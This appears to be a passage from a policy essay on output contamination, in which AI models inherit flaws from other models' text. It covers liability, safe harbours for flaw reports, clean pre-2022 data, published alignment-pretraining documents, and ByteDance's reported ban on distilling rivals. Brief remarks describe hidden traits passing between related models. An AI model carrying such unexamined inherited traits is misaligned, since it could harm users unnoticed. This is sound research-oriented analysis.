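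This would help a patient whose own provider had no money, and it would give A a reason to take care. It is less clear whether the rule would cover distillation, because B's model may share no weights with A's and A may never have agreed to be part of B's value chain. If the rule did cover distillation, A could have to pay in full for an injury that B caused by skipping its tests. A might respond by restricting access for everyone, including safety researchers.

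### Safe harbours and shared incident reports

A safe harbour would limit the penalty for a developer that reported contamination. The case for one is inferred from how current disclosure rules can punish honest developers.

Suppose B breached A's terms by training on answers from A's model, and then discovers the medicine flaw. B thinks there is a 10% chance that A will prove the breach, which would cost B $1 million, so staying silent has an expected cost of $100,000. B has a financial reason to report the flaw only if reporting costs less than that. A safe harbour that capped B's liability at $50,000 would give it that reason without excusing the breach entirely.

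A dishonest developer could exploit the cap by deliberately copying A's answers, then reporting a trivial flaw to pay less. The cap should therefore apply only to reports of serious, previously unreported flaws, and exclude developers that used false accounts. It shouldn't limit what injured users can claim, because they had no part in the breach.

Once B has reported the flaw, other developers need to hear about it. Williams and colleagues include incident reporting among the possible duties for downstream developers, and *Mapping AI Policy* notes that it helps companies and regulators respond faster. The paper also argues that having many developers in a market can make it safer, because one company may notice a problem that another missed. Output contamination weakens this advantage if the companies' models inherit the same flaw, but sharing incident reports would help restore it.

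Developers could report model flaws to each other through the Frontier Model Forum. Fudan University cites an early-April Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation there. Adding reports of flaws would be a modest extension, but they would reach only a few large companies. A small developer that had trained on A's answers would not hear about a flaw unless the Forum published the reports or a regulator passed them on. Companies may also hesitate to show rivals their worst mistakes, so a voluntary system would probably miss some of them.

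### Access to text from before chatbots

In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues propose giving developers access to human-written text from before 2022, when generative AI became widely available. They compare this text to steel made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945. Manufacturers of sensitive instruments valued that steel because it contained less radioactive material.

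They worry about model collapse, the gradual loss of quality and variety described earlier. In their illustration, 1% of people wear red hats and the rest wear blue. A random sample of 20 people has about an 82% chance of including no red hats, and a model trained on it may write only about blue ones. If its writing then halves the share of red hats in the next dataset, the chance that a new sample of 20 includes none rises to about 90%, and red hats eventually disappear.

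Older companies would have an advantage over newcomers because they collected their data before the web filled with model-written text. Burden and colleagues propose requiring holders of large, clean datasets to share them for reasonable payment. A "data trustee", perhaps an international organisation, would preserve old text and collect new text it could verify as human-written. Developers would pay royalties into a global fund, with cheaper or free access for research. Sensitive data could stay with its holder through federated learning, in which a model trains on data without its developer receiving a copy.

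The proposal also covers human feedback. Companies with popular chatbots can ask millions of users which of two answers is better, and use their choices to improve their models. Burden and colleagues would require these companies to offer competitors' models on their platforms, so that newcomers could collect feedback too.

Existing competition law could support such claims only in narrow circumstances. Under EU law, a newcomer would have to show that a dominant company abused its position by withholding data without good justification. The company could cite privacy, copyright or trade secrets, and the case could take years. Germany introduced a data-access rule in 2021, but Burden and colleagues say it hasn't yet proved effective.

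They also acknowledge serious risks in their proposal. A huge central collection would threaten privacy and attract hackers, and someone could deliberately contaminate it. A contaminated collection would spread the same flaw to every developer that relied on it, which is the problem the collection was supposed to prevent.

Other researchers dispute the need for a right to clean data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that the popular fear of model collapse comes from misunderstanding the evidence, partly because researchers define collapse in eight different and sometimes conflicting ways. Developers can also largely prevent collapse by keeping their original human data. These points weaken the claim that contamination will ruin future models, but they don't address the concern about competition, since a newcomer may have no old data to keep.

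Human text from before 2022 is useful for alignment mainly as a comparison. B could train one version of a small model with recent web text and another without it, and see whether a flaw appeared in only one. The older text can be free of other models' flaws and still not be good for alignment, because it contains plenty of bad medical advice and doesn't cover medicines approved later.

### Publishing text that improves later models

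Synthetic text can also make later models safer. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced a model's misaligned choices much more than removing text about AI did. Developers could therefore publish such documents under a licence that lets anyone train on them. Any developer that crawls the web might benefit, including one that is abroad or has never heard of the upstream developer.

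Anti-training clauses are a partial obstacle. If A publishes its own model's text, it can give permission. But if a university uses Claude to write a million documents for other companies to train on, Anthropic's policy forbids the training without authorization. OpenAI's and Google's terms raise the same problem for competing models. Models from OpenAI and Google wrote some of the documents in *Alignment Pretraining*, so a company that wanted to use that approach in a rival chatbot would need to check both companies' terms.

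A developer that found the documents on a public website would often have no contract with the provider, but the university would, and it could lose its account for helping others train competing models. It could avoid the problem by using an open model with a permissive licence, or by paying people to write the documents. An exception in the providers' terms for published safety data would be simpler. This suggestion is an inference from the conflict between the clauses and the experiment. The exception would do providers little harm if it covered only text about how AI systems should behave, and not general answers that a rival could use to copy their models' skills.

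Publishing this kind of text also has risks. People disagree about what good behaviour is, and a company could use the same method to make later models favour its products or politics. A document can also carry unintended traits. A sensible publisher would test the documents on several base models first, then release them with the name of the model that wrote them and the instructions it received. Watermarks would help developers find the text if a problem emerged later, as long as crawlers didn't automatically discard it.

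### ByteDance's reported ban on distilling rivals

A downstream developer can avoid some contamination by refusing to train on rivals' outputs. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, reportedly does this. The most detailed account in English, Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern*, relays a Chinese report based on anonymous sources.

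According to that account, ByteDance told its model team in April 2023 to keep text from OpenAI's GPT models out of its training data. The company later sampled its own models' answers and measured how closely they resembled GPT's, partly to find out whether the people labelling its data had privately used GPT. Such checks are useful for any developer because a contractor can introduce another model's text without telling anyone.

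In December 2023, OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account after an article in The Verge accused the company of secretly using OpenAI's technology to build its own model. ByteDance's spokeswoman said the company had used GPT-generated data early in the project but had since removed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bans TikTok company Bytedance from ChatGPT due to possible data theft*. Caixin's *ByteDance Rebuts Claims It Violated OpenAI Terms of Use* (2023) reported that ByteDance had introduced safeguards in April against breaking OpenAI's terms. The original rule may therefore have been ordinary compliance with an anti-training clause. If so, it is a rare sign that such clauses can influence a rival.

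ByteDance's AI research team, Seed, reportedly debated the policy at least three times from 2025 onwards. Some researchers wanted to train on American models' answers after DeepSeek released R1, and again when American companies began using chips that Chinese companies couldn't buy. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, they suggested that Seed compromise by distilling only open models, which it could run on its own servers. Pekingnology reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, rejected that too and had told the team, "We can accept being temporarily behind, but do not distill." Researchers can still distil ByteDance's own models. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming says ByteDance's Seed team won't rely on AI distillation* (2026) cautions that the original news report didn't describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation.

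Reports disagree about the motive for the ban. The Information's sources said that ByteDance was partly trying to avoid more trouble in Washington over TikTok, while the Chinese account gives TikTok almost no role. *反蒸馏* (胡说成理, 2026), a Chinese commentary, makes a good argument for the second view: the ban covers K3's open weights, even though using them would have created little legal or political risk.

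A Seed executive, Zhu Wenjia, gave technical reasons in December. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* reports that Zhu expects models to do more of their reasoning in a form that people can't read, which would make their outputs less useful for training. He also argued that adding trillions of tokens of distilled data late in training would quickly improve a model but make it hard to tell whether the pretraining had been any good. Zhu didn't mention alignment, but the same difficulty applies to it, because a developer that can't tell where a model's skills came from will also struggle to trace its flaws.

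ByteDance's ban on distilling rival models seems to have held back its own models. *消息称张一鸣反对通过蒸馏手段来提升字节 AI 模型能力* (杨, 2026) reports that employees regard the ban as one reason their language models trail those of other Chinese companies. 胡说成理 quotes the chief executive, Liang Rubo, as admitting in August that the gap with leading foreign models had widened. But ByteDance has kept its customers. The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* puts its Doubao chatbot at 345 million monthly users in March, compared with 166 million for Alibaba's Qwen and 127 million for DeepSeek.

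It is hard to say how much of the technical gap the ban caused, because nobody knows how much distillation helped the companies that overtook ByteDance. For example, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to make K3, but 胡说成理 points out that Fable 5 became publicly available only two weeks before K3 came out. Some American researchers thought that was too little time for distillation.

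The ban also can't keep rivals' text out of a web crawl. 胡说成理 recounts that in May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 said it was Qwen when developers asked it in Chinese which model it was. This most likely happened because Anthropic's training data included Chinese web pages full of Qwen's answers. ByteDance crawls the same web, and outsiders can't confirm from its finished models that it has followed its policy.

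Hidden traits pass most easily between matching models, and ByteDance still allows researchers to train its models on one another's outputs. For these traits, the ban may therefore target the less dangerous kind of distillation. ByteDance would need to test those models just as carefully for inherited flaws, though if one of them harmed a user, there would be no other developer to blame.
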